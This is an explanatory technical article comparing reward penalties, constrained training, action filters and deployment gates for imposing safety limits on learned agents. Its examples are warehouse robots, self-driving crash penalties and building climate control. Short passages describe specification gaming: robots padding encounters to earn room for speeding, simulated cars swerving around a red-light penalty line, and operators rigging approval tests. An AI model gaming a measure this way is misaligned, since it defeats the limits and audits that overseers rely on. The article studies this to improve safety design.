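# Where operational limits belong: in the reward, as hard constraints, or at a deployment gate

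## Operational limits and the three places to put them

An operational limit is a condition that an operator requires a machine's behaviour to meet, whatever else the machine achieves. For example, a building's heating must keep the rooms within a temperature band, and a self-driving car must stay below some rate of crashes. Engineers who write a control program by hand can write the limit into it. A learned agent is a program that acquires its behaviour through training, so the operator has to decide where to impose the limit. The operator can include it in the reward, which is the score the agent is trained to increase. The operator can also impose it as a constraint, either on the training as a whole or on each action. Or the operator can leave the training alone, test the finished agent, and use the result to decide whether to put it into use.

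### A robot with a speed limit

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, as described in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), training finds the policy by trial and error. The agent tries an action, the situation changes, and the training software computes a single number, the reward. The software then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Anything the reward leaves out does not affect this adjustment.

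Suppose a warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to the packing tables and earns 1 point of reward per bin. Its operator adds a limit that the robot may exceed walking speed, 1.4 metres per second, in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters with people. An encounter begins when a person comes within three metres of the robot and ends when the person is further away again. These figures are illustrative, but real machines of this kind do have safety rules. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, including mobile robots, and specifies how to verify them.

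Carrying bins is a goal and the speed rule is a limit. More bins are always better, but a robot that speeds in 1 of 2,000 encounters meets the limit no better than one that speeds in 1 of 1,000. A robot that speeds in 2 of 1,000 fails, even if it carries twice as many bins. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) draw this distinction in *Position*, where they treat a requirement as something to satisfy, not optimise, and a solution that breaks it as inadmissible however well it does otherwise.

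Expressing the limit in a formula requires a second number besides the reward, called the cost, which measures what the limit restricts. Here the cost c of an encounter is 1 if the robot exceeds walking speed during it and 0 if not, so the limit is a ceiling of 0.001 on the average of c. The violation is the amount by which the average cost exceeds this ceiling, and it is zero when the limit holds. A robot that speeds in 3 of 1,000 encounters has a violation of 0.002. A robot that never speeds has a violation of zero, the same as one that speeds in 1 of 1,000.

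### One limit, written four ways

The simplest placement subtracts a penalty from the reward r:

training reward = r − w × c

The factor w is the penalty weight. Putting the limit in the reward draws on the reward hypothesis, an old idea that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, traces the idea to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. If the hypothesis is right, the operator only has to find the right penalty weight for speeding.

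The penalty can take several forms. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives its comparison agents a flat penalty whenever they leave the safe region, once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of 1,000. *FAITH* (2026) uses a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. Neither form includes the operator's limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that rushing past a person saves time worth some fraction of a bin, more in a long empty aisle than in a crowded one. The policy with the highest training reward rushes exactly when the gain is larger than the weight w. If the gain exceeds 0.2 points in 1 encounter of 1,000, then w = 0.2 produces the limit the operator wanted (0.2 is then the limit's shadow price, the reward the robot must give up to avoid one more fast encounter). In a second warehouse with longer aisles, the gain may exceed 0.2 points in 1 encounter of 50,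 and the same weight then allows speeding twenty times as often.

So the penalty needs a weight, which the operator can usually find only by repeatedly training and measuring. Ramirez and colleagues report a case in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and adjusting the penalty to hit that target took seven complete training runs. The penalty also applies only during training. Once the robot is at work, it follows the policy that the penalty helped to shape.

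Constrained training keeps the operator's number in the problem:

maximise the average of r, subject to: average of c ≤ 1/1,000

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a ceiling on expected cost as one of the most popular ways to write a limit. This constraint needs a cost signal recorded separately from the reward, and it too acts during training. It is often enforced with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty weight while expected cost is above the ceiling and lowers it while expected cost is below.

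That may sound like a penalty with an automatic search for the weight, and one might think that the operator could write down the final weight and drop the ceiling. In general this does not work. Suppose all encounters are alike and rushing gains 0.2 points every time. The best robot within the limit rushes in 1 encounter of 1,000, chosen at random. Now try to obtain this robot from a fixed penalty. With any weight below 0.2, rushing always pays; with any weight above 0.2, it never does. At exactly 0.2 all policies score the same, from always rushing to never rushing, and nothing in the reward singles out 1 in 1,000. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through an even smaller example with two states, in which the best policy within the limit also has to randomise, whereas a problem with a single reward always has some best policy that does not. (The post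 grants that randomising is hard to sell where people expect accountability, and a robot that rolls dice over whether to speed past a worker is surely a case of that.)

An action filter leaves the policy as it is and corrects what comes out of it. At every step the policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for the nearest acceptable one:

minimise the distance between the action taken and the action proposed, subject to: predicted speed near people ≤ 1.4 metres per second

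Because the limit concerns what happens next, the filter needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and it has to look more than one step ahead. If the robot drives at 3 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.8 metres to slow to walking speed. A filter that waits until a person is three metres away therefore acts too late, even though the robot has broken no rule until then. Schoellig and colleagues point out that meeting a constraint now does not guarantee meeting it later, so a filter must keep the machine in states from which it can still comply. One version simulates a fixed backup policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to, and hands control to that policy if the simulation finds no safe way to continue. The backup is a fallback controller, a simpler and trusted system that runs when the learned agent is not approved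 or is uncertain. For the robot, it could be a routine that brakes to a halt.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys a kind of filter called a shield. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while others replace an unsafe choice afterwards. A shield can work both during and after training, and its guarantee lasts as long as it is in use, but building one requires a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. The filter above is also stricter than the operator asked, because it doesn't allow for the 1 in 1,000. The survey also describes probabilistic shields, which come closer to the operator's request because they block an action only when its predicted probability of keeping to the rule falls below a threshold.

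The last placement is the deployment gate, a test of the finished agent, separate from its training, whose result decides whether the agent goes into use. If the robot exceeds walking speed in k of n test encounters, the plainest gate is:

approve if k ÷ n ≤ 1/1,000

To use a deployment gate, the operator has to turn the limit into an acceptance criterion that the robot can pass or fail in a test. The criterion needs a measure (the share of encounters with speeding), a threshold (1 in 1,000) and test conditions, such as which aisles and how many people. The gate also needs a test set of encounters, preferably ones not used in training, and is applied once, before use. If the robot fails, the fallback controller does the work instead. In the warehouse, that might be an older program that follows painted lines at walking speed.

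A gate can also pass an agent that does not meet the criterion, an error called a false approval. Suppose a robot's true rate of speeding is 1 encounter in 500, twice what the limit allows, and the test has 1,000 encounters. If the robot passes by speeding in at most one of them, it has about a 41% chance of passing. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, design their gate around this error. They keep evaluation separate from learning because a policy with a higher total reward can be less safe.

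Such gates also exist in practice. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria that the self-driving company Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version of its driving system. One compares predicted collisions per million miles with a benchmark derived from human drivers. Another, on traffic rules, can use success rates per encounter, which closely matches the form of the warehouse limit.

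### On average or at every step

"At most 1 of 1,000 encounters" seems precise, but an engineer could build quite different robots from it.

| Reading of the limit | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| On average over all encounters | average of c ≤ 0.001 | Speeding in 1 of 10 encounters at a blind corner, if the corner has 1% of the encounters and the robot never speeds elsewhere |
| In each encounter separately | chance that c = 1 is ≤ 0.001, every time | The same low rate everywhere, blind corner included |
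| Over a whole shift of 200 encounters | chance of any c = 1 is ≤ 0.001 | Speeding in roughly 1 encounter of 200,000 |
| At every step, without exception | c = 0, always | None |

Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven formulations, including readings much like these four. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning (2024)* uses broader categories, dividing limits into those on a running total, those on a probability and those on each instant. Even the phrase "walking speed" is ambiguous. A robot that spends half an encounter at 0.8 metres per second and the other half at 2.0 averages exactly 1.4, but it is moving at 2.0 when a person meets it in the second half.

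Some limits make sense only under the strict reading. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only when it is on a stable surface. One early release ends the task, even if the robot handled the previous thousand glasses correctly.

Where a limit is placed tends to determine whether it applies on average or at every step, sometimes without anybody having decided which. A penalty or a ceiling on expected cost works on averages. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, note that single steps may exceed a limit on the average over an episode, whereas a constraint on the predicted next state must hold at every step. An action filter also applies at every step. *FISAR* (2020) turns an every-step limit into a limit on a total by counting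 the breaches and setting the ceiling at zero, but it is harder to get a training method to reach that ceiling. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods using soft penalties may produce unsafe policies during training, which matters more on a warehouse floor than in a simulator, and in some cases may have trouble reaching a safe policy at all.

A gate can use either reading, though no finite number of test encounters can prove that a system will never break a limit. Favarò and colleagues argue that a release decision needs both statistics over many miles and evidence of acceptable behaviour in single events.

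### Three questions about any limit

Three questions apply to a limit in any of these places: does it still hold when conditions change, what can an outsider check, and how can it be gamed? The weak points differ depending on where the limit is placed.

Distribution shift means that the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. In December the warehouse hires temporary staff, who walk in pairs and stop without warning, and the operator narrows the aisles to fit more shelves. A penalty weight that suited the old aisles may now produce a different rate of speeding. The ceiling was met on average over the training encounters, but Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data. The filter depends on its model, so it can fail if a wet floor lengthens the braking distance. Jiang and Yang stress that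 any reliability figure applies to the operating conditions of the test, so passing the gate in October is evidence only about the warehouse as it was then.

In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs the agent checks whether it meets its stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated ceiling is a claim others can verify and contest. They argue that a penalty weight contains no such claim, and that lowering it can pass for routine tuning. If the robot was trained with a penalty, an auditor with access to it could still count fast encounters, but would have to get the limit of 1 in 1,000 from somewhere else. A deployment gate does not necessarily make the limit public either. Favarò and colleagues describe what Waymo measures but leave out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators have yet to agree on minimum benchmarks.

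Gaming a limit means satisfying its measure without serving its purpose. It does not require intent, since training favours whatever scores well. Under a ceiling on the share of fast encounters, a robot can trail workers at walking pace through 1,000 extra encounters and gain room for one more fast pass, without making anyone safer. With a filter, the weak spot may be an aisle where the sensors fail to register people, so the filter never corrects the robot for driving at full speed there. People can game a limit too. An operator who wants the robot approved can run the test during the quietest hour of the night, or shrink the radius that defines an encounter from three metres to one.

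## Self-driving cars: what a crash penalty in the reward implies

A penalty for crashes implies a maximum acceptable crash rate, even if whoever chose the penalty never calculated it. If a car earns reward for finishing trips and loses reward for crashing, there is some crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. At any lower rate, driving scores higher. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculated this rate for nine published driving rewards and found that all nine rates were higher than a drunk teenage driver's. Those rewards date from 2017 to 2020, and research on driving has advanced since. The calculation still applies to any penalty, including those developers now use on language models.

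### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The review covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Knox and colleagues included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 as "focus papers" and wrote to their authors for details the papers left out. Then they applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

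| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewarding a style of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, without showing that this does no harm | 13 of 19 rewarded a style; none of the 8 focus papers among them offered a guarantee |
| Preference order | Scoring a trip above one that people agree is better | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
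| Learnable loopholes | Paying the agent for bad behaviour that it can learn | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the agent learns well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Omitting part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

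Two of the checks cover nine papers because a crash was impossible in the tenth paper's task.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came with the driving simulator CARLA. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so on a 1 km trip the crashed car earns about 501 points and the parked car earns none. (Another of the seven was for a racing game, which the reviewers say nobody should judge by road standards.)

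### Working out the tolerated crash rate

The other two rewards rank a parked car above a certain crash, but they could still accept a high chance of one. To find out how high, suppose that a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. If the car crashes on a trip with probability p, the average score for driving is:

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is above zero as long as p is below 10/110, or about 9%. The reward therefore tolerates one crash in 11 trips, which on 5 km trips means roughly one crash per 55 km. (Knox and colleagues count only half the distance of the crashed trip, which gives 52.5 km.) In general:

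km per crash = trip length × (1 + crash penalty ÷ trip reward)

| Crash penalty | Tolerated crash probability per trip | Tolerated distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 km |
| 100 | 9.1% | 55 km |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 505 km |
| 50,000 | 0.02% | about 25,000 km |
| 1,660,000 | 0.0006% | about 830,000 km |

The last two rows come close to human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for the United States and up to one crash per 24,800 km in narrower settings such as San Francisco. A designer who picks a penalty of 100 because it looks large next to 10 is off by a factor of about 450 from the San Francisco figure and about 15,000 from the national one.

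LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds, has the strictest reward in the review. Its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, or about 2,326 points at the car's average speed. The reward also subtracts points for time and acceleration, so a successful 40-metre trip scores −31, and standing still until the two-minute limit scores −120. A crash halfway scores about −2,342. Driving and standing still therefore score equally on average when 96.2% of trips succeed, which is one crash per 1.02 km. (The review's appendix lists −516 for the crash, but the penalty formula gives −2,342, and only that value fits the final result.) The reviewers estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old crashes about 2,000 times less often. For the other reward that passed the preference check, written for crossing intersections, the break-even rate is one crash per 0.11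 km.

These comparisons are rough. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for American 16- and 17-year-olds by 37. They often had to assume a trip length, and they ignored discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Still, better inputs probably wouldn't change the conclusion for any of the nine, given a 2,000-fold gap.

### Tolerated and actual crash rates

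The tolerated rate is the highest crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking. A trained agent may crash much less often. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave simulated cars 1 point for reaching a goal, subtracted 0.75 for a collision, and let the cars continue after colliding. A car that crashes once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is more than it would score by standing still, so this reward tolerates a crash on every trip. Yet in 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, an average of 0.44% of cars collided. Most crashes gain the car nothing, so a small penalty is enough to discourage them.

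The size of the penalty weight matters when taking a risk also earns reward, as speeding did for the warehouse robot. In the worked example, each extra percentage point of crash probability lowers the reward by 1.1 points. If squeezing through a gap in oncoming traffic saves time worth 2 points, doing so raises the expected reward unless it adds more than about 1.8 percentage points of crash probability. To choose a weight that rules this out, the operator has to know the limit's shadow price.

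Some later work varies the penalty weights on purpose. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one neural network to control every car in their simulator, Gigaflow. Each car had its own random penalty weights, which the network received as an input. Some cars drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. For a long test, the researchers set the weights to favour safety, and the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This exceeds the human figures, but the cars drove in simulation among copies of themselves.

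Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu in Estonia and measured the effect of the weights. They drew each car's collision weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions at least one car had a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The weight for leaving the road affected how often cars did so only up to about 0.25. A very low weight therefore makes a car more dangerous, but raising the weight beyond some point may not make the car any safer.

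### The same penalty in other traffic

Many driving rewards still have the form that Knox and colleagues criticised. For example, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up rewards for progress and speed and subtracts a fixed amount for a crash. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks the objectives instead of adding them into one number. In one experiment in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the reward came from models that interpret images and text, with no collision penalty. The agent in that experiment had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods compared.

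None of this keeps the crash rate low once the traffic changes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests cars trained among copies of themselves, some with a simple reward and some with a more detailed one. Both groups rarely caused crashes among such copies, but they caused them more often in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how cars follow one another. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the best self-play policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases in scenes with more interaction, noticeably more than in other scenes, probably because such interactions were sparse in training. More of the same training may not help much, since *CounterPlay* (2026) reports failures to yield that persisted after 100 billion training steps.

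A car can also learn to avoid the penalty while still running the red light. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to swerve around it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A heavier penalty for crossing the line would have increased the incentive to swerve. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection itself on red.

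### Why a very large penalty can stop the car

A crash penalty of 1.66 million would push the agent towards parking before it had learned to drive well. At that penalty, driving beats parking only for an agent that crashes less than once in 166,000 trips, and an agent at the start of training crashes constantly. If it crashes on half its trips, it averages 0 with a penalty of 10, −45 with a penalty of 100, and about −830,000 with a penalty of 1.66 million. Parking always scores 0. Parking is the right choice for such a bad driver, but it gives the agent none of the practice it needs to improve.

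Knox and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own test. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which comparison agents were penalized for collisions but not rewarded for progress. One settled at close to zero speed, and staying put is often the best strategy under such a reward. Another agent, with a richer reward dominated by large safety penalties, often drove too cautiously.

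One remedy is to penalize the car for idling. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an idling penalty of 3.5 and a base collision penalty of 5. But an idling penalty also loosens the crash limit. If the parked car in the worked example loses 10 points, driving scores better than parking up to a crash probability of 20/110, or 18%. That is one crash every 27.5 km, compared with one every 55 km without the penalty. Knox and colleagues prefer to start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or to start training with a small crash weight and raise it to its intended value as the car improves.

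### ROSARL: the case for a large enough penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, make the best case for leaving safety in the reward. They argue that an operator needs no separate constraint, because a large enough penalty for unsafe states makes the best policy a safe one. By "safe" they mean that no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their smallest sufficient penalty, the Minmax penalty, is:

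(lowest reward − highest reward) × D ÷ C

or the lowest ordinary reward, if that is lower still. D, the diameter, is the largest number of steps that any policy is expected to need to finish, from any starting state. C, the controllability, measures how far the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. For every pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances differ most; C is the smallest such difference. The formula makes sense as a worst case. The most that a policy can gain from a risk is the full range of rewards at every step, and if the risk raises the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100, the penalty has to be 100 times that gain to deter it.

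Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any harsher penalty the best policy is safe, whatever the other rewards are. If the safest route is also the quickest, even a tiny penalty is enough, so their further claim that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe cannot be true in general. The proof assumes that every policy considered eventually finishes, that later rewards count in full, that reaching an unsafe state ends the episode, and that C is above zero. An earlier result of this kind, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), assumes more, namely that an agent in a safe state can always find an action that keeps it safe.

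D and C are hard to measure, so in the experiments the agent estimated the penalty while it learned. It used the gap between the highest and lowest scores it had predicted from any state, and in effect set C to 1. In a small grid world with lava and random slips, mild fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and harsh ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The main test used a navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks, changed so that any collision ended the run. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm, or with either of two constrained ones whose cost ceiling was set to zero, kept colliding at a relatively high rate. The agent with the Minmax penalty collided far less often but earned less reward.

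So a penalty can outperform constrained training, at least on a task that fits the theory. Driving fits it less well. A crash does usually end the trip, and the definition of "safe" allows for every policy carrying some risk, but it requires the least possible risk. The safest policy is therefore to cancel every trip if cancelling counts as finishing, and otherwise to drive in whatever way minimises crashes, however long that takes. An operator who would accept one crash per 830,000 km has no way to express that tolerance under this definition.

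The penalty also becomes enormous. Suppose trips last up to 1,000 steps, rewards vary by 1 point per step, and two ways of driving differ by one crash in a million trips. C is then at most one millionth, and the Minmax penalty is at least a billion points, so the car again does not move. With C set to 1, as in the experiments, the formula gives only 1,000 points. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that controllability may be the most critical factor. They expect the estimate to grow each time the agent enters an unsafe state by accident, but on a real road each of those corrections would require a crash.

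### What an auditor can read from the weights

An auditor can calculate the tolerated crash rate, but not from the crash weight alone. LeTS-Drive's penalty of more than 2,000 points tolerates a crash every kilometre, while the 100-point penalty in the worked example tolerates one every 55 kilometres. The difference comes from the length of a trip, the points it earns and the points lost by waiting. Only 1 of the 10 focus papers fully described its reward, discounting, time step and rules for ending a trip, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. In a system like Gigaflow, the reward weights are also an input that the operator can change after training, so the auditor would have to know which settings the car uses on the road.

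*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a different check, which measures how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. This could expose a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. It would help less in distinguishing a reward that tolerates one crash per 25,000 km from one that tolerates one per 830,000 km, unless someone first calculated those figures and showed them to the person. Designers could calculate the tolerated distance themselves and write it next to the weight. A reviewer who might well accept a crash penalty of 100 would surely question it if the note beside it read "one crash per 55 km".

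## Building climate control: one comfort limit imposed in several ways

A designer can calculate the crash rate that a given crash penalty allows. For a building's temperature limit, a similar calculation gives a more useful result, the penalty weight above which the optimal plan never breaks a limit that the equipment can meet. Chen and colleagues tested this in simulated buildings by imposing the same comfort limit as a penalty and as a constraint, with everything else unchanged. They found that such a weight existed, but it differed between buildings, and a weight tuned on one set of buildings was too low for some others.

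### The challenge and its score

The test buildings come from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that runs until January 2027. Contestants submit a single program to control the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of simulated commercial buildings they have not seen. Every five minutes, the program reads the temperatures and equipment status. It then sets the temperature and flow rate of the supplied air and how much of it recirculates, and adjusts a damper and a heating valve in each zone (a room or group of rooms with its own controls).

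The challenge scores every step with a weighted sum of losses:

loss = 0.6 × comfort + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

A run lasts 30 days, or 8,640 steps, and the score is the average loss, so lower is better. The comfort loss is zero while every occupied zone stays within its temperature band. Outside the band, it grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 °C, and faster beyond that. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss has no upper bound, so a controller is always penalised for abandoning comfort. The simulator's original reward, described in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), used a comfort loss that levelled off at a maximum, so letting an already intolerable room get colder added almost nothing to the penalty.

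The challenge puts comfort in the score but treats ventilation as a hard limit. Regardless of a program's output, dampers stay at least 10% open and at most 70% of the air may recirculate, so a program can't save energy by shutting off the air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes handling air quality the same way, which removes one weight from the reward and guarantees ventilation under any policy. Temperature is harder to constrain because a controller sets a damper directly but needs a model to predict how warm a room will be.

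Chen and colleagues set "every zone within its comfort band" as the limit and minimise energy and carbon. They used the challenge's 30 training scenarios, six buildings in five climates each. They also created 48 new buildings with the challenge's generator, one for each of its weather settings, including a climate that the training scenarios lack. The simulator has no randomness, so any difference in score between two controllers on the same scenario comes from the controllers.

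### When a penalty gives the same answer as a hard limit

Take a room that must be at least 20 °C and would settle at 15 °C without heating. Each degree of heating costs 2 units of energy, so the shadow price of comfort is 2. With a penalty on the violation, the controller minimises:

2 × degrees of heating + w × degrees below 20 °C

| Energy per degree | Weight w | Total at 20 °C | Total at 15 °C | Cheapest plan |
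|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | No heating |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | Heat to 20 °C |
| 4 (colder building) | 3 | 20 | 15 | No heating |
| 4 (colder building) | 5 | 20 | 25 | Heat to 20 °C |

With a penalty weight of 1, the controller doesn't heat at all, because each degree below 20 °C saves 2 units of heating and adds a penalty of 1. A weight of 3 keeps the room at exactly 20 °C. In a colder building, where each degree takes 4 units of heating, the same weight leaves the room cold. A hard constraint keeps the room at 20 °C in both buildings without anyone having to choose a weight.

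The argument holds well beyond this example. Let E(v) be the lowest energy cost of any plan with a total violation of v, and suppose that each unit of violation saves at most λ:

E(v) ≥ E(0) − λ × v

Adding the penalty w × v to both sides gives:

E(v) + w × v ≥ E(0) + (w − λ) × v

If w is larger than λ, the right-hand side is smallest when v is zero, so no plan that breaks the limit can beat the best plan that keeps it. The penalty and the hard constraint then have the same solution, which is known as the exact-penalty result. When the first degree of violation saves the most, as it usually does, λ is the shadow price. If a large violation saves more per degree than a small one (perhaps because the operator can switch off a whole boiler), λ has to be at least that larger saving per degree. Chen and colleagues credit the result's use in predictive control to *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty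 Functions in Model Predictive Control* by Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000).

This penalty differs from the one in the warehouse example, where no fixed weight could produce a robot that speeds in 1 of 1,000 encounters. The warehouse penalty applied to every fast encounter, including the ones the limit allowed, while this one applies only to the violation, which is easy to calculate at each step for a temperature band. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

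The penalty also has to grow in proportion to the violation near the limit. If it grows with the square, a very small violation adds almost no penalty. In the example room with a price of 2 and a weight of 3, a squared penalty leaves the room a third of a degree too cold, and a larger weight reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of simulated buildings, uses the squared distance from a target temperature, so an agent can usually gain by letting the temperature drift a little from the target. The challenge's comfort loss is proportional up to 5 °C, so the exact-penalty result can apply to it.

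Finding the right weight is harder than proving that it exists. The weight must exceed the largest shadow price over all the starting states from which the controller can meet the limit. According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), designers generally don't know this bound in advance, so they tune the weight. The weight can also be too large. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that beyond some size it dominates the original objective, and the optimiser can no longer detect changes in that objective numerically.

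### A planner in familiar and new buildings

Chen and colleagues first tested the result with a planner that uses model predictive control. At each step, the planner uses a model to predict the outcome of every candidate action, takes the best action, and plans again five minutes later. The model estimates each zone's next temperature from its airflow and heating, and the software keeps adjusting the model to the building as it runs. One version of the planner had to keep every predicted temperature within the band. The others penalized each degree outside it, with weights from 1,000 to 100,000 watts per degree. The table gives losses in thousandths per step.

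| Planner | Training buildings: score | Comfort part | Energy and carbon part | New buildings: score | Comfort part | Energy and carbon part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
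| Weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

The largest weight matches the hard constraint in both sets of buildings, as the theory predicts. An engineer with only the training buildings would have picked a weight of 10,000, which scores slightly better there than the hard constraint. In the new buildings, it scores 3.9% worse than the hard constraint, saving less than 1% on energy and carbon while almost doubling the comfort loss. A weight of 3,000 makes the score only 7.5% worse in the training buildings, but in the new ones it sacrifices comfort almost everywhere.

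The 3.9% is an average of very uneven results. A penalty weight of 10,000 was more than 1% worse than the hard constraint in only 6 of the 48 buildings. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis and 3.8% in Fairbanks, but made no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. On the competition's hidden buildings, the planners scored almost the same, 0.01184 with the penalty and 0.01185 with the hard constraint. A tuned weight may well transfer to most buildings, but the operator can't tell from the training scores which will be exceptions.

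Chen and colleagues estimate the shadow price from the training results. When the weight falls from 10,000 to 3,000, the comfort part of the score rises by 0.88. Dividing by the comfort weight of 0.6 gives 1.47 units of comfort loss. Energy and carbon fall by 0.22. Each added unit of comfort loss therefore reduces energy and carbon by about 0.22 ÷ 1.47 = 0.15 but adds 0.6 to the score, roughly four times as much.

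The estimate is an average over a wide range of weights, and it doesn't show which weight a planner needs in another building. The same calculation for the new buildings, between weights of 100,000 and 10,000, gives only about 0.09, even though some of those buildings need the higher weight. This is probably because the two scales measure different things. The planner's weight is in watts per degree five minutes ahead, so it depends on how much heat a zone needs to warm up, while the score measures the lost productivity of the people in the zone.

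The energy needed to avoid discomfort also varies within a single building. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a heat pump, using twelve penalty weights as well as hard constraints. At the lowest weights, the planner's best option was not to heat at all, as in the example room. At moderate weights, avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort (one degree outside the band for one hour) took between 0.1 and 0.6 kilowatt-hours for the whole house. Switching from the largest weight to a hard constraint took about 13 kilowatt-hours for each additional degree-hour avoided. An operator who sets a hard limit uses energy at that higher rate to remove the last bit of discomfort, and may never find out unless someone measures it.

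Weights could transfer better if designers adjusted them for each building. *Building2Building* divides the comfort and energy terms by constants that depend on the building type and a baseline controller's performance, so that one weight can serve many buildings. This corrects for differences in scale, but two buildings with the same constants can still have different shadow prices. Researchers often choose weights by trial instead. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 building-control studies that found 68 reward structures weighted this way. A comfort band needs no conversion between buildings because it is set in degrees, which mean the same thing in every climate.

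### When the penalty is the better choice

A score can also give comfort less weight than the energy and carbon needed to provide it. Chen and colleagues recalculated the training results with lower comfort weights in the score, keeping the energy and carbon weights at 0.2 each. They needed no new runs because the planner never uses the score.

| Comfort weight in the score | Best planner |
|---|---|
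| 0.6 or 0.2 | Hard constraint, level with the best penalty |
| 0.06 | Penalty of 3,000, by 1.8% |
| 0.02 | Penalty of 3,000, by 2.5% |
| 0.006 | Penalty of 1,000, by 28% |

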